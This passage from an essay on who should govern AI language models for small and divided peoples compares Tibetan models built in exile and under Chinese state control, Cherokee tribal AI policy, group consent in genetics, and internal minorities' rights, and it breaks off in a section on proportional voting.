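In the Canadian cases, members living away wanted a share of the power held by members at home. Among Tibetans, only the exiles can organize freely. About seven million Tibetans live under Chinese rule, and the exile population is perhaps 2% of that number. The exiles elect a parliament in Dharamsala, in northern India. Thirty of its 45 members represent Tibet's three historic provinces, but people living in those provinces cannot vote for them.

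Monlam AI is also based in Dharamsala. The Monlam Tibetan IT Research Centre developed it under Geshe Lobsang Monlam, a monk and programmer ("geshe" is a monastic degree). Lhamo Tso's (2026) notes from one of his talks, published in Tibetan in the *Tibet Times*, describe a people scattered for more than sixty years across Tibet, India and the West, with no government of their own to support those abroad and another government controlling those in Tibet.

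According to the International Campaign for Tibet, a group that campaigns against Chinese policy in Tibet, Monlam AI has operated since 2023. It offers translation, speech tools and text recognition for classical and everyday Tibetan. Nyidon's *China's 'first Tibetan AI' claim contested as Dharamshala's Monlam AI predates DeepZang* reports that in November 2025 the centre presented an upgraded language model, Monlam Think, and said its Melong.ai platform had overtaken Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek at understanding and writing Tibetan. Phayul's *Monlam AI Studio unveiled at 4th Manifest of Tibetan IT research outfit* (2026) reports that another product, Monlam AI Studio, followed a year later.

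The centre is open about its loyalties. StratNews Global's *In Tibetan LLMs, It's Dharmshala's Monlam Vs China's DeepZang* describes a section of the centre's website that shows the Dalai Lama and other teachers under the heading "Blessings and Guidance of our Gurus". A small team under one founder controls the model. Exiled Tibetans can criticize the model in their own newspapers, which is valuable but doesn't give them a vote on its output.

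### DeepZang, launched in Lhasa

In March 2026 the company Choknor launched DeepZang in Lhasa, the capital of what China calls the Xizang Autonomous Region. *Tibetan large language model DeepZang unveiled in China* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, quotes the founder, Tenzin Norbu, as saying that minority languages "now have their own voice in the age of AI." The training data include nearly 70 million matched pieces of Tibetan and Chinese text and more than 30,500 hours of speech in the three main dialect groups. *China's DeepZang AI Aims to Improve Tibetan Translation* (2026), from the state-owned outlet Sixth Tone, reports that the team collected the data in places including libraries, medical institutions and monasteries.

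State media called DeepZang the world's first Tibetan large language model. *World's first LLM for Tibetan language, DeepZang, launched in Lhasa* (Nyima and Daqiong, 2026), a report in the state-run China Daily, mentions a certificate to that effect from a body called the World Record Certification Agency. Exiles dispute the claim. One campaigner cites a chatbot's answer that Monlam AI was first, which is weak evidence, but Monlam's November 2025 presentation did come four months before the launch in Lhasa. Xinhua's narrower claim that DeepZang was the first Tibetan model to complete China's national registration for generative AI is easier to accept.

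Choknor runs the model, but its registration indicates that the state has final authority over it. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the state decides which services may register. Tibetan Review's *China launches 'World's first Tibetan large language model'* (2026) reports that Tenzin Norbu told the state-run Global Times the model would help in "preventing the dissemination of distorted ideologies and values". In October the company added that the model could contribute to social stability and long-term security.

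The International Campaign for Tibet tried DeepZang from India and published translations of selected answers. When asked about the word "Tibet", DeepZang replied that the region had been an inseparable part of China since ancient times. When asked what "Dalai Lama" means, it gave the title's Mongolian origin and then called the present Dalai Lama "a hypocrite wearing a religious mask". It responded to questions about the Tibetan national anthem and about Tibetans who set themselves on fire in protest with a request to ask about "legally compliant content". The group has a motive to choose the worst examples, but these answers closely match official Chinese policy and the stated aim of DeepZang's founder, so there is little reason to doubt them.

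People disagree even about the name DeepZang. The campaign group hears the Chinese "Zang", from "Xizang", where Tibetans would say "Bod". In *DeepZang, Monlam Think, and the Future of Tibetan AI*, Passang (2026) gives the name a Tibetan reading, "Tér-Tsang" or "Treasure House", and appears to welcome the model as something the language needed.

The practical benefits may be considerable. Choknor says nearly 400,000 people use DeepZang, in Tibet and in neighbouring provinces with many Tibetan speakers. More than 70% are between 18 and 40, according to *全国首个！“DeepZang”藏语大模型探索弥合AI时代语言鸿沟新路子*, a report by Du (杜, 2026) in the state-run China Youth Daily. Sixth Tone describes doctors who use the model to talk to patients, and herders who use it to draw up contracts for selling yaks, which they need whatever the model says about the Dalai Lama.

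### What Tibetans in Tibet can say

The same uses strengthen the herder's claim to a say. Global Times' *China's first Tibetan-language LLM DeepZang upgraded for applications including grassroots governance* (2026) reports plans to extend the model into public services, education and healthcare. If the only doctor in a district speaks to patients through DeepZang, those patients can't easily opt out, so they have a stronger claim to influence its wording than any exile.

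Tibetans can, at least sometimes, complain publicly about DeepZang as a product. The International Campaign for Tibet collected comments from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where some users called the app a breakthrough and others complained about its price, speed and translation errors. A few went further, including one who wrote that ordinary people couldn't afford it and that it was there to polish the image of Xi Jinping, China's leader. But the group chose which comments to include, and nobody can tell how many others the censors removed. Complaining about the price also doesn't give anyone a way to change what the model refuses to discuss.

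Tibetans inside China can say even less about Monlam AI, the exiles' model. The International Campaign for Tibet says China has banned access to both Monlam.ai and Melong.ai, so Monlam AI mostly reaches Tibetans who have left. DeepZang, the model under state control, is meant partly for "global users", and exiles can open it, so it reaches Tibetans on both sides of the border.

López-Guerra's argument fits this case poorly. It excludes absent members so that the people who live under the laws can decide, but the people in Tibet have no free vote on either model, so excluding the exiles would leave no Tibetan constituency. Bauböck's limit on later generations also fits poorly, because it suits families who have another state to protect them, and many Tibetans born in India are stateless.

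The exiles therefore have good grounds for building a model and deciding what it outputs, but they don't have a mandate from seven million people. This will matter in small choices such as vocabulary. Exile speech tends towards the central dialect, so a new word for "vaccine" that the team picks in Dharamsala may sound foreign to a nurse in Amdo, who has no way to object. Monlam's team could keep the regional words alongside its own and record which decisions it made without hearing from people in Tibet, so that it can revise them if it ever gets the chance.

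## People and data that belong to several communities

Tibetans in Dharamsala and Tibetans in Lhasa live under different governments but belong to one people. A person may also belong to two peoples, with a mother on one people's roll and a father on another's, so that both count him when they vote. Where a clan belongs to a village and the village to a people, all three may want final authority over the clan's songs. Several communities may also claim the same letter because the woman who wrote it two centuries ago has descendants in each of them.

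These overlaps cause different problems. The man who belongs to two peoples may get two votes where others get one. Someone has to choose the level at which to ask permission for the songs, and decide how many of the claimants to the letter must agree.

### Two ballots from one person

Suppose the committee in the invented case holds one vote among enrolled members and another among speakers, then adds up the ballots. Members cast 31,500 of 60,000 votes in favour of retelling the stories, and speakers cast 18,000 of 30,000, so combined support is 49,500 of 90,000, or 55%. But the 15,000 enrolled speakers have voted twice. On the combined list of 75,000 people, which counts each person once, support was 58%. Enrolled speakers are a fifth of the people but cast a third of the ballots, and only 40% of them support the proposal, so counting them twice lowers the overall percentage.

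The proposal passes either way here. If only 20% of enrolled speakers supported it and everyone else's opinion stayed the same, 54% of the people but only 48% of the ballots would be in favour, so double counting would defeat it.

Double voting also happens in real elections. In 2014 the newspaper editor Giovanni di Lorenzo, a citizen of both Germany and Italy, admitted on television that he had voted twice in the European Parliament election, once as a German and once as an Italian. Voting in both countries' national elections would have been unobjectionable, since each government makes laws for him as its citizen. But the European election filled a single parliament, so his two votes gave him twice the usual say in it.

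Two votes are fair when a person has two stakes and the votes are not added to the same total. An enrolled member who speaks the language may vote on grammar as a speaker and on the stories as a member. She may even vote twice on one proposal if it needs separate majorities of members and speakers, because extra support in one group cannot make up for a shortage in the other, as it could if the ballots were combined.

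Enrolled speakers may have more at stake and deserve the extra weight, but if so, the committee should choose a weight and defend it openly. The number of lists a person appears on is a poor measure of what she stands to lose, and anyone who can join another list can increase that number.

### How many claimants must agree

Suppose five bodies have a claim on one archive, and a company asks to train a model on it. Each body has a 0.8 probability of agreeing, independently of the others. If all five must consent, the company succeeds with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If consent from any one is enough, the company fails only when all five refuse, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2⁵, or over 99.9%.

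The table also shows results for when each body agrees with a probability of only 0.2. In the last column the probability is 0.8 again, but the bodies are not fully independent. In half of all cases they share one judgement, so all five agree or all five refuse, and in the other half they decide separately.

| Consent needed from | Each agrees with probability 0.8 | Each agrees with probability 0.2 | 0.8, with a shared judgement half the time |
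|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 33% | 0.03% | 56% |
| At least three | 94% | 6% | 87% |
| Any one | 99.97% | 67% | 90% |

Requiring consent from only one of the five bodies favours whoever is asking. Even when each body is likely to refuse, the company gets permission two times out of three, and it can start with the body that most needs money. Requiring consent from all five favours the most reluctant body and anyone who prefers the status quo. It also lets the last body to sign demand a larger payment than the other four received.

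Assuming that the bodies decide independently leaves most of this out. Bodies that hear the same arguments tend to decide alike, which makes the results of the different rules more similar. Rivals may instead decide differently, with one refusing because the other agreed. The probability that a body agrees also depends on the rule. A council that knows another council's signature would be enough has less reason to hold out, because it would only lose the fee by refusing.

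The company's chances improve if it can ask again every year. Under the unanimous rule, its chance of succeeding at least once rises from 33% to 70% after three years, assuming each year's decision is independent. Because publishing a model is final while a refusal lasts only until the next request, it seems reasonable to require unanimity for publication and much less agreement for uses that a community can stop. For example, each of the five communities could use the archive in its own classrooms without asking the others.

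### The dispute over group consent in genetics

This assumes everyone knows which five bodies to ask. Geneticists argued about that question in the 1990s, after a 1991 call for a worldwide collection of DNA from different populations. United Nations bodies and advocacy groups warned that the plan could lead to commercial exploitation and discrimination. Findings from a few volunteers can affect relatives and neighbours who never gave a sample, so some argued that the group should have to consent as well as the individual.

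*Human Rights and Human Genetic-Variation Research*, a 1997 National Academies chapter, recommends that researchers first consult a group's suitable representatives while the research plan can still change, and then seek approval through whatever process the group uses for collective decisions. Each volunteer must still consent separately.

The chapter also explains why this is difficult. Traders from the Rabaul area gave the name "Nakanai" to people on the island of New Britain, who now use it themselves. But the Nakanai are several groups of villages with different languages and histories, and among themselves they identify by village and clan. A researcher has to choose which of these levels to treat as the community. Asking local people is a good start, but the answer depends on who is asked, so the chapter advises against relying on one or two sources.

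Juengst (1998), in *Groups as Gatekeepers to Genomic Research*, thought this problem made group consent unworkable, and the article's subtitle calls the idea "conceptually confusing, morally hazardous, and practically useless". Geneticists study populations that interbreed, while the groups able to give permission are social ones, such as tribes and villages, and the two seldom coincide. Because populations are nested inside one another, no group is the correct one to ask. If only one village agrees, the results also describe neighbours who did not consent, but a decision by the whole people overrules the villages that refused. In *Group Identity and Human Diversity*, Juengst also asked what else group consent would entail, such as whether a group could withdraw from a study or claim confidentiality.

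Foster, Sharp and colleagues (1999) were more hopeful after working with two communities. In *The Role of Community Review in Evaluating the Risks*, they proposed that communities review research plans. Members could identify culturally specific risks that outsiders would have missed. Sometimes the review had to include private units such as families. Existing ethics procedures could take members' comments into account without necessarily giving the community a veto, and the review could also help with recruitment.

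This answers part of Juengst's objection. Someone looking for risks does not need to find the one correct group, because she can ask the clan, the village and the people as a whole and learn something from each. But getting authority to proceed still requires knowing whose refusal is final, and a review without a veto leaves the final decision with the researchers.

Later experience supports both sides to some extent. *A contextual integrity approach to genomic information* discusses work by Tsosie and colleagues, who object that researchers recruit Indigenous people in cities by individual consent and never consult their tribes. Dropping group consent because the groups' boundaries are unclear makes this easy to do. On the other hand, *Ethical challenges in genetic research among Philippine Indigenous Peoples* reports how hard it was to sort people into groups in the Sulu Archipelago. Geneticists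 commonly look for volunteers whose four grandparents all came from one group, but families there had long moved and married between islands, and the groups' names were complicated.

According to *Social and Communicative Functions of Informed Consent Forms in East Asia*, Taiwanese law requires Indigenous peoples' collective consent both for research on them and for publishing the results, though in 2017 officials were still debating how to implement the rule. Separate consent for publication would suit AI models well. A village might let engineers train a model on its recordings, then hear the result before deciding whether anyone else may have it.

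Model builders have one advantage over geneticists because speech archives usually record who spoke, where and when, so builders can often tell whose permission to seek before training starts. But like geneticists, they face spillover, because a model trained on one valley's speech will also answer people from the next valley.

### Three Cherokee governments and one language

The Cherokee language shows how these difficulties combine. The United States recognizes three Cherokee tribes: the Cherokee Nation and the United Keetoowah Band, both in Oklahoma, and the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina. Hoskin (2021), in *Tri-Council*, calls them "separate, sovereign governments". The Cherokee Nation has more than 470,000 citizens, many times more than the other two combined. Northeastern University's *To save Cherokee language, a digital tool shares tales of Standing Rock* puts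 the number of native speakers at about 2,000, many of them over 70.

The Cherokee Nation adopted its first AI policy in August 2025. Anadisgoi's *Cherokee Nation signs first AI policy, vows to protect language, culture* reports that any use of AI involving the Cherokee language needs the backing of fluent speakers. Principal Chief Chuck Hoskin Jr. said speakers "must always be at the helm" of such decisions. A governance committee approves or limits AI tools more generally. Starr, Bunch and colleagues had recommended such a committee in *Report of the Artificial Intelligence, Data Sovereignty, and Cybersecurity Task Force*. The report's list of committee roles includes a lawyer from the attorney general's office but reserves no seat for a speaker.

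The Cherokee Nation has a list it could use for a speakers' vote. It has kept a roll of first-language speakers since April 2019, according to the Council of the Cherokee Nation's *An Act Amending Title 31 of the Cherokee Nation Code Annotated* (2026). The Nation keeps the roll as a historical record and uses it to help decide who qualifies for certain services. As a voting list, it would leave out anyone who became fluent as an adult.

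Opinion in North Carolina may be quite different. Davin, Dornburg and Francis (2026), in *Should AI be used with the Cherokee language?*, surveyed 91 people at an Eastern Band celebration in June, among them elders, speakers, enrolled members and learners. Opponents of using generative AI to teach Cherokee outnumbered supporters by four to one. They worried about distortion of the language, environmental harm from data centres, and companies that would train on Cherokee material and charge for the result. One respondent would accept a model the tribe trained itself and ran on its own servers. A survey of 91 people at one event cannot establish the views of the whole tribe, but it gives little reason to assume that the Eastern Band would approve whatever the Cherokee Nation approves.

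The three tribes are separate governments, and each can release its own recordings without asking the others, so in practice any one tribe's consent is enough. *The Power of Language* (Hoskin, 2026) describes a new online Language Hub through which the Cherokee Nation was offering lessons and recordings to citizens and the public in September 2026. This is good for learners, but if a company trained a model on such recordings, it would also be a model of the Eastern Band's language, whatever that tribe had decided. Members of the United Keetoowah Band work with Northeastern University on a separate archive of historic Cherokee writing, from myths to letters from prison. Some such documents may concern the ancestors of citizens in all three tribes.

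#### The joint bodies

The tribes have two joint bodies, which have fared differently. One is the Tri-Council, an annual meeting of the three tribal councils. It declared a state of emergency for the Cherokee language in 2019, according to Hansen's *Two resolutions passed at Cherokee Tri-Council*. The Cherokee Nation has since left. KGOU's *Cherokee Nation withdraws from council of Cherokee tribes over disagreements* (2025) reports that the Nation's representatives complained that the United Keetoowah Band used the meetings to attack the Nation's sovereignty. The Band blamed Hoskin and said the other two tribes would carry on. The tribes were still talking in June 2025, when Eastern Band leaders met the governments of both Oklahoma tribes, according to the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians' *Eastern Band Delegation Visits Oklahoma to Strengthen Intertribal Partnerships* (2025).

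The other body deals only with language. *Speaker's Consortium held in Cherokee* (McLaughlin, 2014) reports that speakers from the three tribes had been meeting for eight years to coin new words and revive old ones, partly for immersion schools. The Cherokee Nation's *Cherokee Language Consortium*, updated in August 2026, still describes an agreement among the three tribes and two universities. Each tribe appoints fluent speakers and second-language learners, who meet quarterly and elect their officers. According to UBC's *Cherokee Language Consortium Word List*, the consortium's word list covers both major dialects, Western and Eastern.

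The Consortium is the obvious place to discuss a shared model, but its job is limited to vocabulary and teaching materials. When a tribe appoints a speaker to find a word for "computer", it does not authorize that speaker to license the tribe's recordings. The narrow job may also be why the agreement has outlasted the Nation's place in the Tri-Council, since a tribe loses little if the others coin a word it dislikes. Giving the Consortium power over data could draw it into the larger quarrel. It would be safer for the Consortium to advise on a model's language while the three governments keep the power to consent.

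A joint body also has to choose between one vote per citizen, which would let the Cherokee Nation decide everything, and one vote per tribe, which would let the two small tribes outvote the great majority of Cherokee citizens. It also has its own boundary, which determines who is represented. Smoky Mountain News' *Cherokee tribes voice joint opposition to recognition for Lumbee, other tribes* reports that the Tri-Council opposed recognizing several groups that it said wrongly claimed Cherokee identity. Whatever the merits of those claims, a fluent speaker who belongs to none of the three tribes has no government to appoint her to the joint body.

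### The case against dividing authority by function

Letting speakers decide about language and the people as a whole decide about culture suits overlapping memberships, but it can give each group control of the issue it cares less about. For example, most members might be learners who would like the people's stories opened to everyone but care far more that the model is patient with their mistakes. Fluent speakers might want the model to insist on strict grammar but care far more about keeping the stories closed. If members decide on the stories and speakers on the grammar, the stories will be opened and the model will be strict, so each group loses on the issue that matters more to it. In a single assembly, the learners could agree to keep the stories closed in return for a patient model. Two boards could make the same bargain, but each would have to trust the other to keep it.

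Divided authority also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a mistake. If the model tells a tourist a garbled version of a sacred story, the language board can say it checked only the grammar, and the culture board can say it approved a correct version. Each additional board that must approve a proposal also makes it less likely to pass. If three boards each approve 80% of proposals, independently of one another, about half of all proposals fail.

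*Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) accepts that communities overlap and nest, but argues that membership, jurisdiction and territory (roughly Miller's three variables) have to be settled together. This is a reason not to create a new electorate for each new function. Someone has to check that the boards' decisions are compatible, or the language board may plan around recordings that the data board is about to withdraw.

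Reserved seats keep some of the benefit with fewer drawbacks. The 2026 Cherokee legislation provides for an advisory board on immersion schools with at most five members, all citizens. At least two must be fluent speakers, and at least two must have five years' experience in schools. Speakers and teachers then have to bargain with each other. However, the speakers can still be outvoted three to two, and a fluent teacher could apparently count towards both minimums. Speakers also need a veto over the few decisions where being outvoted would do lasting harm to the language.

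### Letting users choose, and building separate versions

Software can let each user choose whose rules apply, which governments can seldom do. A Cherokee learner could pick the Eastern or the Western dialect, and someone who belongs to two peoples could switch between their settings. This works well when a rule mainly serves the person choosing, but it fails when the rule protects someone else. If one tribe's settings allow the model to describe a ceremony and another's forbid it, anyone curious will pick the permissive settings, and the second tribe's rule will protect nothing. Restricted knowledge can then be shared with only one community's consent.

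Each community could instead build its own version, as the Eastern Band respondent suggested. Each would then control its model's output and could switch the model off without asking anyone. But Cherokee has about 2,000 native speakers, so three separate models would each be trained on only part of a small supply of speech, and the smallest tribe would probably get the worst model.

A compromise is to train one base model on material that all the communities agree to share, and then let each community build its own add-on. Engineers can leave the base model's weights unchanged and train a much smaller set of additional weights on one community's recordings. Each community keeps its add-on on its own servers, with its own dialect and restrictions, and can delete it at any time. Removing its recordings from the base is harder, because the base would have to be trained again without them, and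 the other communities' add-ons would then need retraining too. The communities should therefore agree before training on what goes into the base, who may hold a copy, and who pays for retraining if one of them leaves.

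## Minorities who dissent inside the community

When a community runs its own add-on on its own servers, a majority or a council inside the community decides how the model behaves, rather than outsiders. Suppose the council trains the model to say that a wife must move to her husband's village. Some younger women think the custom was never that strict, but their children now hear the strict version from the school's computers. A foreign company's model, whatever its faults, would have had too little information about the custom to favor either version.

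Dissenters like these are an internal minority, though they may be numerous, since women are about half of most peoples. Kymlicka (1998), in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, argues that a group's own leaders can oppress its members as badly as the surrounding state can, so self-government needs checks. Kymlicka also warns against taking leaders' word for what tradition requires. Members who demand their rights often want to keep the tradition and help interpret it. The younger women are in this position, and whoever picks the training data has a large advantage over them.

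### Protection from outsiders and restrictions on members

Kymlicka's best-known proposal separates two kinds of claim that a group may make. *Multiculturalism as Fairness* (Kukathas, 1997) summarizes them as external protections, which shield the group from decisions of the larger society, and internal restrictions, which limit members' right to question and revise traditional authorities and practices. Kymlicka thinks liberals should accept external protections that make groups more equal, but should reject internal restrictions.

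Refusing a licence to a tourism company is clearly an external protection, and training the model to deny that any member has ever become a Protestant is clearly an internal restriction, but many rules are both. A model that tells certain stories only to initiated men withholds them from tourists, but also from the storytellers' daughters. Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, points out that policies for cultural survival often work through children. A school model that answers only in the people's language protects the language from English, but it also restricts a pupil who wants to study physics in the city. Kymlicka's distinction is therefore better for classifying a rule's effects than for classifying the rule itself. It still helps the committee look for a version of the rule with the same protection and less restriction, such as a login that admits members of both sexes and keeps tourists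 out.

Kymlicka is also more cautious about enforcement than the distinction suggests. According to *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (Zucker 2022), he would have the state withhold support from groups that severely restrict their members, but use force only against gross abuses such as slavery or mass expulsion. Otherwise he prefers dialogue and incentives. By analogy, a foundation could refuse to pay for a feature that reports girls' questions to their fathers, but the government should not seize the model.

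Zucker objects that Kymlicka and his critics all treat the state as a bystander that chooses whether to step in, when states have often helped to create the inequality. An 1869 Canadian law, for example, brought in band councils that only men could elect. A developer can make a similar mistake without ill will if it accepts only a council's signature on every question about the model, because doing so strengthens the council against everyone who disagrees with it.

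### Whether freedom to leave is enough

Kukathas's own position is much simpler. According to Zucker, Kukathas holds that a group may impose almost any rule on its members, and may even leave children unschooled, as long as members can leave without losing their lives. A practice is legitimate if its participants acquiesce in it. His one condition is that there must be a wider society open to those who leave.

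Kymlicka, in *Liberal Theories of Multiculturalism*, compares three views of what the right to leave a community requires. Kukathas asks only for a formal legal right. Joseph Raz asks for an effective right, which includes knowing what the larger society offers and having the skills to succeed there. Susan Moller Okin thinks even this is too weak for women, and wants the state to act against sexist practices and stereotypes that keep them from leaving. Zucker notes that a woman who leaves may lose her property, custody of her children, and her family and friends.

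Leslie Green made a related argument in *Internal Minorities and their Rights* (1994). If leaving a group would cut someone off from her religion or culture, staying does not show that she consents to how the group treats her, so she keeps rights against it even if she is free to leave. This seems right, since few people would let a government censor newspapers because its citizens are free to emigrate.

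Okin's remedy is harder to accept. She wants the state to enforce individual rights against groups, but makes an exception for groups that have recently suffered colonial or similar oppression. In those groups, women who defend a traditional practice should be taken seriously if they are consulted in a truly non-intimidating setting and give good reasons. Zucker replies that this makes outsiders the judges of women's reasons. The legal theorist Ayelet Shachar similarly complains that Okin portrays women who stay loyal to their culture as victims without agency. Okin's requirement of a non-intimidating setting is still worth keeping. A committee could hold a secret ballot among women on how the model describes marriage, without asking them to justify their votes.

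Religious dissenters may belong to more than one community. *Cultural Rights and Internal Minorities* discusses Protestants among the Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest, and criticizes two common defences of cultural rights for assuming that each person identifies with only one cultural community. A Pueblo Protestant belongs to both a church and a Pueblo. He may want a model that translates hymns into his language, and if he followed advice to leave the Pueblo, he would have to give up one community to keep the other.

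### Julia Martinez and Sandra Lovelace

In two legal cases, women who had married non-members asked a body outside their community for help, and the outcomes differed.

Julia Martinez was a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico and lived on its reservation. In 1941 she married a Navajo man. Two years earlier the Pueblo had adopted an ordinance that admitted the children of men who married out, but not the children of women who did. It also barred naturalization, so her husband couldn't join and make the children eligible. The trial court found that her daughter Audrey and many children like her had grown up in the Pueblo, spoke its language, Tewa, and were Santa Claran in culture. But they could not vote in tribal elections, hold secular office or inherit their mothers' homes, and they had no right to remain on the reservation after their mothers died.

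The mother and daughter sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which bars tribes from denying anyone "the equal protection of its laws." The trial court upheld the ordinance, reasoning that the people of Santa Clara should decide which traditional values to keep because they have to live with the decision. The appeals court disagreed, partly because the rule was recent and did a poor job of identifying who was culturally Santa Claran.

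In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the Pueblo by seven votes to one, without deciding whether the ordinance was fair. It held that federal courts could not hear the complaint at all:

1. The Pueblo had sovereign immunity, and Congress had not clearly lifted it.
2. The Pueblo's governor had no such immunity, but the Act expressly provided only one federal remedy, habeas corpus, which lets a person in tribal detention challenge that detention.
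3. The justices would not infer a wider remedy. Congress had considered and rejected other forms of federal review, and it had wanted to protect tribal self-government as well as individual rights.
4. Tribal institutions could still apply the Act, and they might understand questions of custom better than federal judges.

Justice Byron White dissented. Santa Clara's council both made the laws and judged complaints about them, so Martinez could appeal only to the body that had excluded her children.

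Sandra Lovelace was born a Maliseet and grew up on the Tobique Reserve in Canada. She lost her Indian status in 1970 when she married a man without it, while Indian men who married non-Indian women kept theirs. After the marriage ended, she returned to the reserve with her children but had no legal right to live there. The band council gave registered Indians priority for new houses. She told the committee hearing her case that she could stay only because supporters had threatened violence if anyone tried to remove her.

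Canada conceded that the law needed reform but argued that, to protect reserve land, someone had to define who was an Indian. It said that descent had traditionally run through the father, which Lovelace disputed, and that nineteenth-century lawmakers had seen white husbands as a greater threat to the land than white wives. It added that Indians themselves disagreed about changing the rule.

The UN Human Rights Committee's *Sandra Lovelace v. Canada* (1981) found for Lovelace on fairly narrow grounds. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights had bound Canada only since 1976, so the Committee could rule on the continuing effects of her 1970 loss of status but not on the loss itself. Article 27 protects the right of members of a minority to enjoy their culture and use their language with other members. The Committee reasoned that people who grew up on a reserve, kept their ties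 and want to maintain them normally belong to the minority, whatever national law calls them. Lovelace's community existed only at Tobique. Canada could limit who lived on reserves, but only with a reasonable and objective justification, and keeping her out was neither reasonable nor necessary to preserve the tribe's identity. One member, Nejib Bouziri, would also have found sex discrimination. Canada removed the marriage rule in 1985.

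| | Martinez | Lovelace |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the rule | The Pueblo | Canada's Parliament |
| Who lost standing | The children of a woman who married out | The woman herself |
| Who heard the case | A court of the surrounding state | An international committee |
| What it had to decide | Whether it could hear such a complaint | Whether the rule's effects denied her her culture |
| Result | The rule stayed | Canada had breached the Covenant |

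The two decisions can be reconciled despite their different results, because a person can consistently believe that a state's courts should stay out of a people's membership rules and that the state should not write those rules. But neither decision addresses how a people should treat its own members. The Committee's test is a better guide to that, and a people could adopt it voluntarily. Audrey Martinez would easily pass the first part, since she grew up in the Pueblo and kept her ties to it. Excluding her, a Tewa speaker, also seems unnecessary for preserving Santa Claran culture, although the trial court thought control over membership was basic to the Pueblo's survival.

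Suppose the Pueblo had built a Tewa model at the time and let only members vote on it. Of about 1,350 members, the 150 who lived elsewhere could have voted, but Audrey, who lived at the Pueblo and spoke Tewa, could not. Barring her from using the model would be even harder to justify. A new house for Lovelace meant one fewer for a registered member, while another person using a model takes almost nothing away from the others. Protecting scarce resources is therefore a much stronger reason to limit housing than to limit access to a model.

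### Shachar's shared jurisdiction

White would have sent Martinez to a federal court, and the majority sent her back to the Pueblo. In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), Shachar proposes dividing authority over such disputes between the group and the state. In family law, for example, one would decide status, such as who is married or who belongs, and the other would distribute property. At defined points, members could turn to the other authority if the first failed them. The group would then have a reason to treat its members well, because they could otherwise take that part of their affairs to the state.

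In Martinez's case, the scheme could let the Pueblo control its membership roll while another authority secured her children's home. Similarly, the community could decide how an AI model explains marriage customs, while an outside health board guaranteed that any woman could get medical answers from the model. If the committee ignored a woman's complaint for sixty days, she could take it to the board.

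The main difficulty with shared jurisdiction is finding the second authority. Kymlicka explains in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* why many American Indians reject the federal Supreme Court for this role, even when they accept the principles it is supposed to apply. The court had upheld the conquest and dispossession of their nations, and none of its judges was Indian. Neighbours may also see a woman who takes her complaint there as a traitor, which makes it harder for her to use the court. Shared jurisdiction would work better if the community had helped to choose the second authority.

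### Leaving a model and leaving a people

A member who dislikes the model can usually stop using it without losing her membership in the community, her home or her family ties. This makes Kukathas's position more plausible for models than for peoples. If three good models work in the community's language and one responds to women with lectures about obedience, switching to another is an adequate remedy for most of its users.

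Kukathas argues that people have a credible freedom to leave a community only if a wider society is open to them. Applied to AI models, this means another model must exist and be open to people who leave the first. When a small language has no other model, as is often the case, an elder who speaks only that language has no credible freedom to leave, even by Kukathas's standard. A bilingual member can switch to an English model, but only by giving up the community's language for that task.

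Quitting also doesn't change the model's answers to other people. If those answers teach schoolchildren that Protestants have betrayed their ancestors, a Protestant who never uses the model still has to live among those children.

Dissenters who leave can make things worse for those who stay. The idea of exit rights draws on the work of the economist Albert Hirschman, who contrasted exit with voice, the attempt to improve something by complaining. Women who stop using the model because of its answers about marriage are likely to stop complaining about them too, which leaves those who stay with fewer allies.

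Zucker proposes a "gradational" form of exit, in which a member can withdraw from a single practice without leaving the community. This suits software well. A member might turn off the model's corrections of her dialect but keep its dictionary, or ask for several accounts of the marriage custom when the default answer includes only one. Such settings take little effort and need no permission from a court, but like any user's choice, they don't change the answers other users get.

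### How the majority's norms enter without a vote

The model's default answers may favour the majority even if nobody proposed that they should. For example, suppose a large valley and a small valley use different words for "grandmother". If the large valley has 80% of the people and supplies 80% of the recordings, the model may use its word by default.

The first effect comes from the data, from which the model learns to expect the large valley's word about four times in five. If the engineers set it to always produce the most likely word, the small valley's word drops from 20% of the recordings to 0% of the answers.

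The ratings can also put the small valley at a disadvantage. Suppose the committee draws raters at random from both valleys, and each rater prefers the word used at home. If three people rate each answer and the engineers keep only the majority view, the small valley's word wins 10.4% of the time. Adding raters makes the process look more careful but lowers that figure, which falls to 5.8% with five raters.

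In a common method of training, the two effects multiply. For a choice between two answers, the result is roughly

new odds = old odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β),

where β is a number the engineers choose, and a smaller β lets the ratings change the model more. The recordings give odds of 4 to 1 for the large valley's word, and so do the raters. With β = 1 the new odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, so the small valley's word appears in about 6% of answers. With β = 0.5 they are 4 × 4² = 64 to 1, and it appears in about 1.5%. The procedure still passes the anonymity test, because it treats all raters alike. Few members of the committee will have heard of β.

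Old records can favour one side in the same way. Zucker describes how colonial courts and officials in South Africa wrote down African customary law in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Their code treated women as permanent minors, who could not own property or go to court without a guardian. The legal scholar T. W. Bennett reports a widespread belief that the code exaggerated women's subordination. A model trained on such a code would present the officials' version as the custom, because the unwritten practice left no text to train on. Young people face a milder form of this problem. Archives consist largely of old people's speech, so a spelling checker trained on them may mark teenagers' words as mistakes.

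The committee can correct much of this once it looks for it. Counting each of the small valley's recordings four times would make the two words equally common in the data. Raters from the small valley could judge the answers meant for people who live there. Before every release, the engineers could also report how often each valley's words appear. But someone has to choose which groups to count, and a group that nobody has named will not appear in the report.

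### Ten contested rules

A formal vote can exclude a minority just as completely. Suppose 100 people have to settle ten rules about the model, such as which dialect it uses and whether it translates hymns. On every rule, the same 80 people want one version and the other 20 want a different one. If a majority decides each rule separately, the 20 lose all ten votes.

A proportional method gives each side a share of the decisions that matches its share of the people. In one simple version, everyone receives ten points, and deciding a rule takes 100. A majority of 80 people can then decide eight rules, while a minority of 20 can decide two. The minority will use its points on the rules it cares about most.

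| Method | Rules won by each of the 80 | Rules won by each of the 20 | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, same split every time | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Majority vote, a different 20 lose each time | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Proportional method, same split every time | 8 | 2 | 6.8 |

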